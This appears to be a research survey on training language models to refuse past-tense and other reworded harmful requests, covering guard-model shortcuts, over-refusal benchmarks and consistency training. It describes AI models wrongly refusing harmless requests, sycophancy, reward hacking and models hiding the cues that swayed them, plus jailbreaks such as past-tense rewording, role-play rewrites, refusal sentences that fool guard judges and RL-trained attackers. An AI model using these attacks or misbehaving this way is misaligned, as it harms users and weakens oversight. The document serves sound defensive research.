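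Phrasing harmful content as a question can also affect refusal after the user has affirmed that content. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) compared a harmful statement with the same content put as a question and then explicitly affirmed. In 13 selected cases, the model refused the statement but not the affirmed question. The two versions still differed inside the model, and correcting for that difference restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. The sample is small and selected, but it suggests that affirming a request's meaning does not fully remove the effect of its form.

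The part of the hypothesis about languages is also too simple. Research from 2025 found nearly parallel refusal directions across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found this for Belarusian but not for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. At the layer where the researchers measured refusal in English, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one, and using it had almost no effect on refusal in English. The Bashkir signal was strongest several layers later.

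Tense and language therefore differ less sharply than Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed. Models seem to share some of the harm signal across tenses, and their refusal does not carry over equally to all languages. The better-supported explanation for the past-tense gap is that refusal depends on a request's form as well as its harm. This would also explain why a few hundred examples can close the gap, since the model only has to connect a signal it already has to a refusal. No published test shows whether plain fine-tuning makes that connection for all tenses or just for the past.

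### A refusal shortcut in guard models

Guard models, which label other models' answers as harmful or safe, are a clearer example of how training data teaches a shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets used to train guard models. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". A guard trained on this data could learn to treat an answer with refusal wording as safe, even if harmful instructions follow.

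The researchers inserted a stock refusal sentence into otherwise unchanged harmful answers. In one test, when the sentence came at the start, at least one of the three they tried made WildGuard, a guard trained on WildGuardMix, change its verdict from harmful to safe for 38% of the answers. Three unrelated sentences did so for less than 1%. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers changed their verdicts for about 5%, hardly more than with unrelated sentences. Those guards may differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the variety made them more robust.

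Feng and colleagues then removed much of the shortcut without retraining. Switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components in seven guards cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16% to 3%, and the guards still recognized real refusals about as well as before. The shortcut and the ability to recognize refusals therefore use partly different components, much as command form and harm seem to be separate signals in chat models.

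Past-tense augmentation creates the same kind of pattern in the training data if developers reword only the harmful requests.

The shortcut also affects some of the evidence on rewording, because researchers use guard models as judges. Klerings and colleagues used WildGuard, whose errors were nearly all compliant answers marked as refusals. An answer that opens with an apology and then complies could cause this error. Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, which also had the shortcut, though less strongly. Choosing the safest of 128 answers gives such a judge 128 chances to mistake a harmful answer for a safe one, so their measure of latent ability is probably somewhat too high.

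## The cost in wrongly refused harmless requests

Adding past-tense refusals to the training data usually makes a model refuse more harmless requests too. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, over-refusal rose from 3% to between 6% and 61%, depending on the training mix. Every added example ends in a refusal, so the model can lower its loss by more often refusing requests that resemble those examples in topic or form.

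### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

In a toy model, a chatbot's refusal score for a request is the sum of contributions from the request's features, and the logistic function turns that score into a probability of refusing. A harmful past-tense question has three relevant features: the past tense, a sensitive topic and a harmful aim. If the chatbot refuses such questions 5% of the time, their score is −2.94. To refuse them 90% of the time, it needs a score of 2.20, which is 5.14 higher. All three features appear in every added example, so training raises each contribution equally, by about 1.71.

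A harmless past-tense question on the same topic has two of the three features, so its score rises by 3.43. If the chatbot refused such questions 1% of the time before, it now refuses them 24% of the time. A harmless present-tense question on the topic has one of the features, so its refusal rate would rise from 1% to 5%.

These figures are only illustrative, because real models can learn combinations of features. They still suggest that harmless past-tense questions are the most likely to be wrongly refused, and that wrongful refusals also increase for present-tense questions on the same topics. Training on ordinary conversations lowers the contributions only of the features those conversations contain, and few of them ask about the history of a sensitive topic.

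A small number of examples can tie refusal to a single feature. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on 256 harmful requests, each containing one of five words such as "shoot" or "steal". Every reply explained why the request was harmful, but only the replies to requests containing one chosen word (about 51) also included a stock refusal sentence. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88% with no stock refusals. For "steal" the share fell from 64% to 52%, and for "drug" from 80% to 70%. For harmless questions about money, the share fell almost as much when the stock refusal was attached to a different word, so the effect was not always specific to the chosen word.

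Tense augmentation has a similar design, since the stock apology follows only past-tense questions. The past tense is much more common than the word "shoot", but no one seems to have run the same experiment on tense.

### What the over-refusal tests measure

Researchers measure over-refusal with collections of harmless requests that look harmful. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on several of these collections. Two judge models had to agree before a reply counted as a refusal.

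| Test | Harmless requests | Refusal rates across the six models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench's harmless set | 100 | 3% to 10% | Too small to show modest changes |
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% to 2.8% | Too easy for current models |
| OR-Bench's hard set | 1,319 | 6% to 33% | May include requests that really are harmful |
| FalseReject's test set | 1,187 | 15% to 45% | Many requests are ambiguous |

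Each request in the JailbreakBench set counts for one percentage point, so the increase from 3% to 6% with the mildest past-tense mix is only three requests and could easily be chance.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains handwritten harmless questions with words that look dangerous out of context, such as one about how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of these questions. Current models answer nearly all of them, so the test can still detect a large increase in wrong refusals but would probably miss a small one.

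*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is larger because models wrote its prompts. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as five harmless ones, and three other models filtered out any that were still harmful. This produced 80,000 prompts. The hard set contains those that at least three leading models refused. Cui and colleagues estimated that, at worst, about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the filter are really harmful. That would be 1,440 of the 80,000, more than the entire hard set. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so a sizable part of the hard set could be prompts that models were right to refuse, unless later checks removed them.

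In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had one model write harmless prompts that sound dangerous while another tried to judge whether they were. They kept a prompt only if at least one model refused it, and people then checked the test set. Many of the prompts have both a safe and an unsafe reading, so the best reply may be a partial answer. The paper therefore uses three labels: refusal, safe partial answer and full answer. A test with only refusal and answer labels cannot show whether a model has moved from full answers to cautious ones.

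Both model-written sets contain only prompts that some model refused, so a 45% refusal rate on FalseReject does not mean that a model refuses nearly half of all sensitive questions.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are detected. On Jordan's full collection, which includes harmful prompts, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% according to a rule that looks for refusal phrases and 20.9% according to the judges. That model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to refuse conversationally, the rate was 7.0% by the rule and 11.5% by the judges. Cui and colleagues had found gaps of only one or two points on two earlier models. The rule is especially risky for comparing a model before and after refusal training, because the training can change how the model words its refusals.

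On OR-Bench's hard set, Anthropic's separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Refusal training would change only the model's share.

### Harmless questions about the past

There seems to be no published test of harmless past-tense questions, the kind that tense augmentation is most likely to make a model wrongly refuse. The closest is a group of 25 XSTest questions about historical events, such as why Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait. Llama 2 fully refused 32% of these with its original system prompt and 4% without it, and GPT-4 refused none.

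Those questions are about well-known events, but tense augmentation mostly produces questions about how people once did something. A model could still explain the invasion of Kuwait but refuse to say how smugglers hid alcohol during Prohibition. Newer tests may also miss such refusals. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, includes instructions to generate most of its harmless borderline questions in the present tense.

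Developers could build a basic test by using the rewriter that made their training data to put JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests into the past tense, then comparing refusal rates in both tenses before and after the patch. If refusals rose much more for the past-tense versions, the model would have learned to treat the tense as a sign of harm. With 100 questions, a refusal rate of 3% would have to rise to about 12% for the increase to be distinguishable from chance, so a larger set would be better. It should also include history questions written by people.

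### What a few percentage points mean for users

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 1% of them, or 10,000, are harmless but borderline. The untuned model would refuse 3% of these, or 300. The model trained with the 5% mix would refuse 22%, or 2,200, an increase of 1,900. Because the experiment measured both rates on only 100 requests, the true increase could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 2,800. The refusal rate across all requests would rise by just 0.19 percentage points, which a developer watching only the total could easily miss.

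The benefit depends on how many people attempt the attack. Suppose 100 people a day make a harmful past-tense request, and each tries up to 20 rewordings. Judging by the GPT-3.5 Turbo results, 74 would succeed against the untuned model, 24 against the one tuned on the 2% mix, and none against the one tuned on the 5% mix.

| Change | Extra harmless requests refused | Harmful answers prevented | Refusals per harmful answer prevented |
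|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model to 2% mix | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 2% mix to 5% mix | 1,600 | 24 | 67 |

The second step causes about eleven times as many wrongly refused harmless requests per harmful answer prevented as the first. That may be worthwhile for requests about weapons but not for requests about cheating in exams, which is a reason to choose the training mix by topic.

### What more refusal data did in Egida

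In the Egida experiments, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also tested their four DPO-trained models on both OR-Bench sets. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable for three of the models as the amount of training data grew. Llama-3.1 70B's began to climb after about 2,000 examples and passed 20% on both sets near 4,000.

They then trained two of the models on much larger datasets, adding prompts from other collections. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1 8B's refusal rate reached about 35% on the full OR-Bench set and 70% on the hard set. Qwen2.5 72B's rate stayed stable even with 100,000. These rates come from matching answers against a list of phrases that includes general expressions such as "I cannot" and "harm reduction", so they may count some cautious but useful answers as refusals.

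Both large models were trained with the same learning rate and batch size, so those settings do not explain the contrast between them. Model family may explain some of it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and found that refusal behavior persisted within families across generations and sizes, with Llama models refusing more than Qwen models. But Qwen2.5 7B refused nearly every harmless test request after supervised fine-tuning on data with 30% past-tense refusals.

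With up to about 6,500 examples, all four models kept their scores on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks of general ability. But Llama-3.1 70B's score fell sharply on a version of the MMLU knowledge test in which models write out their answers. That test measures word overlap with the correct answer, so a model can lose points by refusing or changing its style even if its knowledge is unchanged.

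With 10,000 or more examples, Llama-3.1 8B also did much worse on the written test, but its leaderboard score stayed fairly steady. Qwen2.5 72B lost around 10% of its leaderboard score at 100,000 examples, even though its refusal rate stayed stable.

### Whether a safer model must refuse more

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Al Hasan and Biswas, however, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones.

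Cui and colleagues measured safety by counting refusals of harmful prompts, so a model that refuses readily scores high on both safety and over-refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas also counted answers as safe if they engaged with the prompt without producing harmful content. On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of harmful ones. Airavata, a model developed for Hindi, refused 40.70% and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70%.

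Neither study measured the effect of adding refusals to a single model or tested past-tense rewordings. But the second result shows that heavy refusal is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety on plain requests. What the model learns to distinguish probably matters more than how often it refuses.

### Adding harmless examples

The simplest remedy is to add more ordinary conversations to the training data. In the past-tense experiment, this lowered over-refusal, but the model trained on the highest proportion of them also complied with more attacks.

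Harmless twins are more precise. A twin resembles a harmful request in topic and wording but is safe to answer, and developers pair it with a helpful reply. In the toy calculation, a past-tense twin lowers the contributions of tense and topic without changing the contribution of the harmful aim.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, tested the idea on Llama-3 8B with about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 harmless requests similar to the refused ones. Even this small share of harmless requests made the model better at refusing what it should without wrongly refusing other requests. The refusals covered many kinds of request, including unanswerable questions, so the result is not specific to safety.

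Zhang and colleagues trained base models on 12,000 examples from Tulu 3, a general instruction dataset, either alone or with 1,300 harmless prompts from FalseReject and their answers. The models trained on Tulu 3 alone already refused nearly all harmful requests.

| Model and training data | Harmful requests handled safely (StrongREJECT) | OR-Bench hard set refused | FalseReject refused |
|---|---|---|---|
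| Llama-3 8B, general data | 99.4% | 55% | 43% |
| Llama-3 8B, with FalseReject | 99.7% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general data | 99.4% | 47% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with FalseReject | 100% | 23% | 1% |

The drop in refusals on FalseReject is partly due to training on prompts from the same generator. The smaller drop on OR-Bench is better evidence that the improvement extends to other harmless requests. The models also resisted several jailbreaks at least as well as before, though Zhang and colleagues did not report a past-tense test.

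For tense augmentation, the twins would be harmless past-tense questions on the same subjects as the harmful ones. Developers may already have some, because a rewriter can accidentally turn a harmful request into a real history question.

### The disagreement over mixing in harmless data

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe data into safety training. They replaced or supplemented their attack prompts with general preference data in several proportions, and every mixture left the model more vulnerable to attack than training on attack prompts alone did. Andriushchenko and Flammarion relied on ordinary conversations to keep their model useful.

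Adding ordinary data weakened protection in both experiments. The disagreement is about whether that loss is acceptable, and Egida's advice is based only on attack success. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did not report over-refusal for the mixtures, although reducing it is the main reason to add harmless data. In their own larger runs, Llama-3.1 8B refused most of the hard set, which is a strong argument for at least trying harmless data.

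DPO's frozen reference copy gives some protection against broad changes, which plain supervised fine-tuning lacks. Developers using around 2,000 DPO examples may reasonably leave out harmless data, since refusal rates in Egida had barely changed at that point. Leaving it out is hard to justify with supervised fine-tuning or with much more DPO data.

The harmless data in the Egida mixtures and the conversations in the past-tense experiment were also general. Neither experiment included harmless twins, which train the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones rather than just to answer more. The FalseReject results suggest that twins can reduce over-refusal without the loss of safety that general data caused in the Egida experiment. A direct comparison would train the same model with DPO on attack prompts alone, attack prompts with general data, and attack prompts with twins,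 and measure attack success and over-refusal each time.

### Setting the refusal rate after training

Retraining a model for every change in the refusal rate is expensive. Jain and colleagues avoid this by starting each training reply with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for answers. The trained model then refuses a new request if the probability it assigns to the refusal token is above a threshold the developer chooses.

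Suppose the refusal token gets a probability of 0.7 on a harmful past-tense question and 0.4 on a harmless history question. A threshold of 0.5 refuses only the harmful question, while 0.3 refuses both. If both questions get 0.6, no threshold can separate them. Developers can use the token to choose among the trade-offs the model has learned, and adding twins to the training data improves those trade-offs.

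Jain and colleagues also trained a model with five refusal tokens, one for each category of request. Suppressing one token usually changed refusals in its own category and had little effect on the others. A developer could try giving past-tense refusals their own token and raising its threshold if users complained that the model refused history questions. This is untested, and giving the past tense its own category might encourage the model to refuse requests because of their tense.

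### Replacing the stock apology

In their main experiment, Kim and Kim changed the replies in the refusal data instead of adding requests. They mixed their 256 harmful requests with 1,024 ordinary instructions and trained Llama-3.1 8B on several versions of the replies.

| Reply to harmful training requests | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
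|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reasons | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the refusal sentence nearly doubled the share of harmless questions answered but made the model slightly less safe. On four harder safety benchmarks, the model trained on reasons alone was about as safe as the one trained on refusals with reasons. Even a harmless fixed opening, "Thank you for asking!", cut the share of harmless questions answered from 71% to 44%. The repeated opening therefore seems to cause much of the drop, whether or not it expresses a refusal.

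When adding past-tense requests to refusal training, a developer could replace the stock apology with replies that explain what is wrong with each request. It is unknown whether this would protect against past-tense attacks as well as the apology did. Testing it would require a judge that evaluates the whole answer instead of looking for refusal phrases.

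## Training for the same answer whatever the wording

In plain augmentation, a developer has to choose a reply for each reworded request. Consistency training instead uses the model's own answer to the plain request, so nobody has to write a refusal or a helpful answer by hand. The developer records that answer and trains the model to respond the same way to the reworded version. The model learns to refuse rewordings of requests it already refuses, and to keep answering harmless requests it already answers when the wording changes.

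Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the method on Google's Gemma and Gemini models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They argue that stored training replies go out of date in two ways. If a company changes its policy, as OpenAI did when it moved from refusals to safe completions, old refusals still train the model to follow the old policy. Replies from an older model can also make a newer one less capable. In an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, they fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on replies from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, but only to 89.1% when they trained it on its own fresh replies.

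For harmful requests alone, this training differs little from augmentation, since developers can already use a model's own refusals as the replies, as Brugere and colleagues did. Its advantage is greater for harmless requests, because the same procedure produces training replies for them too.

### Matching the output or the activations

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the output. Chua and colleagues developed it in 2024 to reduce sycophancy, and Irpan and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks. It has three steps:

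1. Take a plain request x and an altered version x′.
2. Before training starts, have the model answer x. Call the answer y.
3. Fine-tune the model for one pass to give the answer y when it reads x′.

The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning:

L_BCT = −Σₜ ln p_θ(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the recorded answer, and p_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to that token, given x′ and the earlier tokens.

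Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, matches the model's activations while it reads the prompt and uses no reply at all. A frozen copy of the original model reads x, and the model in training reads x′. The loss compares their activations at the tokens that end both prompts:

L_ACT = average over l and t of ‖h_θ(x′)[l, t] − h_θ₀(x)[l, t]‖²

- h[l, t] is the list of activations at layer l and token t.
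- θ stands for the weights in training and θ₀ for the frozen original weights.
- The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences. If a list had only two numbers, (1.0, −2.0) for the plain request and (0.4, −1.2) for the altered one, the loss would be 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

Training moves only the activations for x′, since those for x stay fixed as the target.

Irpan and colleagues first checked that matching activations could work. When Gemma 2 2B read questions containing a misleading suggestion, they replaced its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion, and the share of answers that avoided the suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Training on every token position made the model unstable, so they used only the longest ending shared by the two prompts. If the altered prompt only adds text before the request, that ending can include the whole request.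 The two stop-sign questions from earlier, "What tools would cut down a stop sign?" and its past-tense version, share at most a question mark and the formatting markers after it.

### Results on Gemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash

The training requests came from HarmBench. Irpan and colleagues altered them by adding role-play instructions or extra text, or by hiding them in a long list of harmless requests. They kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

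They also trained two comparison versions. One used DPO, with the model's reply to the plain request as the preferred response and its reply to the altered request as the rejected one. The other used ordinary fine-tuning on replies from the previous model generation, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first figure in each cell below is the attack success rate, averaged over two jailbreak tests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. The second is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests the model answered, averaged over XSTest and WildJailbreak.

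| Model | Untrained | ACT | BCT | DPO | Older model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47% / 83% | 19% / 82% | 9% / 80% | 12% / 76% | not run |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58% / 84% | 19% / 85% | 10% / 81% | 8% / 81% | not run |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% / 94% | 58% / 95% | 27% / 89% | 22% / 89% | 11% / 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% / 95% | 48% / 97% | 15% / 91% | 10% / 81% | 12% / 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% / 94% | 38% / 88% | 6% / 76% | 6% / 74% | 13% / 85% |

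BCT reduced jailbreaks more than ACT on every model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%. ACT barely changed how often the Gemma models answered harmless requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fewer of them, but the drop is within the margin of error because the two harmless tests had only 86 and 105 prompts. Applying both methods to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about the same result as BCT alone.

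The share of harmless requests answered after BCT fell most on Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 18 points. The training data contained no harmless requests, so this drop does not show that consistency training fails to preserve helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues left them out to compare the methods in isolation, and expected adding them to reduce over-refusal.

DPO was about as safe as BCT, but Gemma 3 27B answered far fewer harmless requests after DPO. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on older replies from Gemini 2.0 Flash worked better than the argument about staleness would predict. It protected the model less than BCT did, but the model answered more harmless requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash is only one generation older, so its replies may not have been outdated enough to do much damage.

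### Reasoning models and adaptive attacks

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, got the opposite ranking on five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained each model on about 100 harmful requests paired with rewritten versions, plus 100 harmless instructions paired with unchanged copies to preserve ordinary behavior.

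Their rewrites are the closest precedent for tense augmentation because they usually shared no text with the plain request. Both prompts still ended with the same chat formatting, about six tokens long, so ACT can be used even when every word of the request has changed.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts per request, and one harmful answer counted as a success.

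| Model | Attack success: untrained | ACT | BCT | MMLU change: ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | −7.9 points | −2.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 30% | −5.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% | −3.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% | −2.7 | −0.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% | −5.8 | −2.4 |

This may be because BCT has to teach a reasoning model to reproduce long stretches of thinking, while ACT acts just before the thinking begins. To test this, Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with compliant reasoning from the undefended model. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most BCT models lost their protection.

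ACT lowered MMLU scores more than BCT did. MMLU also doesn't measure refusals of harmless but sensitive questions, so these results don't show whether ACT harms reasoning models as little as it harmed Gemma.

### Training on the model's own attempts

BCT trains the model on fixed answers that it wrote in response to a different prompt, so it never gets feedback on the mistakes it makes when it reads the altered one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed this. The model in training, called the student, answers the altered request. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the plain request and scores each token of the student's answer:

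δₜ = ln p_student(yₜ | x′, earlier tokens) − ln p_teacher(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Training lowers δ. If the student opens with "Sure" with probability 0.6 and the teacher with probability 0.02, δ is ln(0.6/0.02), or about 3.4, and training makes that opening less likely. If the first word of a refusal has probability 0.3 under the student and 0.9 under the teacher, δ is about −1.1, and training makes the refusal more likely. The student keeps writing new answers during training, so the feedback reflects its current behavior.

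Han and colleagues trained on 100 HarmBench requests with role-play rewrites and tested on 100 others. The on-policy method and BCT both kept attack success to about 4% or less against prewritten rewrites of the test requests. The researchers then ran an adaptive attacker like the one above on 83 of the test requests. The last three columns give scores on hard science questions (GPQA), mathematics problems (MATH-500) and a test of following instructions exactly (IFEval).

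| Model | Training | Attack success | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | On-policy | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | On-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
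| | BCT | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | On-policy | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The on-policy method gave the best protection, but it reduced capabilities more than the title's "minimal capability degradation" suggests. Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on both science and mathematics, and all three models followed instructions less well.

The comparison probably understates how well BCT can work. After BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored far below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA, so it had mostly stopped giving usable answers, and its perfect safety score means little. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the same model lost only 2.4 points on MMLU after BCT. Their harmless instructions may explain part of the difference, though the training settings also differed.

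The on-policy method is also slower. Training the three models took about 16 hours, compared with about 20 minutes for BCT.

### Matching how often a behavior occurs

BCT and ACT try to make everything about the response the same. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, match only the rate of one chosen behavior. They sample many answers to both versions of a prompt and use reinforcement learning to bring the two rates together. Each answer to the altered prompt earns the reward

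r = −(p − p_ref) · (T − p)

where p is the rate of the behavior under the altered prompt, p_ref is its rate under the plain one, and T is 1 if this answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model picks the answer a user suggested 40% of the time when the prompt contains the suggestion and 5% of the time when it doesn't. An answer that follows the suggestion earns −0.21, and one that doesn't earns +0.14. When the rates are equal, the reward is zero.

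Imran and colleagues tested rate matching on sycophancy, not on jailbreaks. They wanted to avoid a side effect of BCT. BCT trains the model toward an answer that never mentions the misleading cue, and afterward models mentioned the cue less often even when it had changed their answer. Rate matching mostly avoided this side effect. A similar effect in refusal training would make it harder for developers to see in a model's reasoning that it had treated a harmful request as a question about history.

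Rate matching needed only 64 pairs of prompts, while BCT needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. But rate matching sampled 128 answers for each prompt, so those 64 pairs required 16,384 answers.

### Whether it works on alterations left out of training

Consistency training teaches sameness only for the alterations in its training pairs. Most of the jailbreak results above do not show whether it extends to other kinds:

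- Irpan and colleagues tested on a mixture of jailbreaks that the models had and had not seen in training, without separate scores for the two.
- All the prewritten attacks in the study by Han and colleagues were role-play or scenario rewrites, in both training and testing. The adaptive attacker could invent others, but it started from examples of the same kind, and its instructions asked for framings and scenarios.

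None of the published experiments on consistency training seems to include a change of tense.

Imran and colleagues tested transfer by training two models to ignore one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and then testing them on five others. On Llama 3.1 8B, both BCT and rate matching reduced the average influence of the held-out cues. On GPT-OSS-20B, only rate matching did. BCT made that model more likely to defend a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation, the only cue that spanned more than one turn.

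Shah and colleagues also tested ACT and BCT on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing. They trained on two simple forms of the attack and tested on a benchmark held out of training. The attack success rate on Qwen3-8B fell from 73.9% to 2.7% with ACT and to 4.0% with BCT. But when they trained an attacker against each defended model, it succeeded on 59% of test cases against ACT and 94% against BCT, nearly as many as against the undefended model. A model that resists a new set of fixed attacks can therefore still be vulnerable to attacks trained against it.

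Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, trained Gemma 3 27B against one problem and tested it on others. After BCT on jailbreaks, the model gave in to misleading suggestions less than half as often. Attacks that supply the opening words of the model's reply also became less effective, raising compliance by 34 points instead of 52. But the attack success rate on ClearHarm, the jailbreak test, hardly changed, moving from 49% to 51%. Irpan and colleagues measured a drop from 76% to 11% with the same model, method and source of test requests. The different starting rates suggest that the two groups used different attack prompts, and their training setups also differed.

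Training can also make a model worse in other situations. When Gautam and colleagues trained the model to stay calm after a user repeatedly rejected its answers, attack success on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. They concluded that consistency training transfers when two situations call for the same correction, and can backfire when they call for opposite ones. By that reasoning, training on past-tense requests might help with other rewordings of harmful requests, since all of them call for refusal, but it could also make the model refuse harmless history questions.

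### When the plain answer is already bad

If a model answers a plain request badly, consistency training teaches it to answer the rewordings badly too. Irpan and colleagues warn that this can make a model consistently unsafe, and they avoided it by keeping only the requests that the model already refused.

Imran and colleagues cite evidence of the danger from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026). Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to misbehave in a particular way and then applied consistency training. In sycophantic models, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 points on average and lowered it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, though less reliably. But both methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success, by about 50 points. They also reduced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow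 kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly more broadly, by about 17 points.

Africa and Mani think the difference is in how stable each behavior is across prompts. A sycophantic model flatters the user in much the same way whatever the prompt, so its answer to the plain prompt is often sycophantic too. Reward hacking varies much more from prompt to prompt, so training for consistency can remove it. The harm also depended on the starting model. Across the consistency methods they tested, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base models but hardly changed in versions that had already had ordinary chat training.

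They also measured harmful compliance on StrongREJECT, where 0 is the safest score and 1 the worst. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Most of those runs used methods other than ACT and BCT, and fine-tuning of any kind can weaken refusals, so the increase is only a reason for developers to retest refusal after consistency training.

Consistency training has few unsafe answers to copy when a commercial model refuses nearly all plain requests. But the models that Said and Sani audited often gave unsafe answers to plain requests set in West Africa. Consistency training on such requests would spread the unsafe answers to other wordings, and filtering out the requests that got unsafe answers would leave their subjects without any protection.

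### When the past-tense version is a different question

Consistency training assumes that altering a prompt doesn't change the right answer. That is true when a role-play introduction is added to a harmful request, but not always when the tense changes. "How do doctors treat a fever?" and "How did doctors treat fevers in 1800?" need different answers, and training the model to respond identically would teach it to answer the second with modern medical advice. The same meaning drift affects augmented refusals, but in consistency training it can spoil harmless examples as well as harmful ones. Irpan and colleagues warn more generally that a model may learn to ignore too much of its prompt.

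All three methods would cause this problem. BCT would train the model to give the modern answer to the historical question. The on-policy version would penalize words that suit a historical answer, because the teacher is given the present-tense question and would assign those words low probability. ACT would make the model's representations of the two questions more alike just before it answers, which might remove the distinction between them. Developers would have to remove pairs whose questions differ in meaning before using any of these methods.

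Rate matching looks better suited to changes of tense because it constrains only how often one chosen behavior occurs. A developer could train the model to give usable harmful instructions as rarely for past-tense requests as for plain ones, while still letting it answer history questions as history. This would require a judge that can tell a historical account from a usable method. Imran and colleagues list jailbreaks only as future work.

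## Patching one rewording after another

Training on some rewordings protects unevenly against others, so developers often fix weaknesses one at a time. When someone finds a rewording that works, the developer generates more examples of it and retrains the model or a filter in front of the model. That rewording then stops working, and attackers look for another.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion captured part of this cycle in 2024. Besides past-tense requests, they tried an older attack, GCG strings that other researchers had optimized on an open model, Vicuna. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the success rates were:

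| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Strings optimized on Vicuna | 47% | 1% |
| Past tense, 20 attempts | 47% | 65% |

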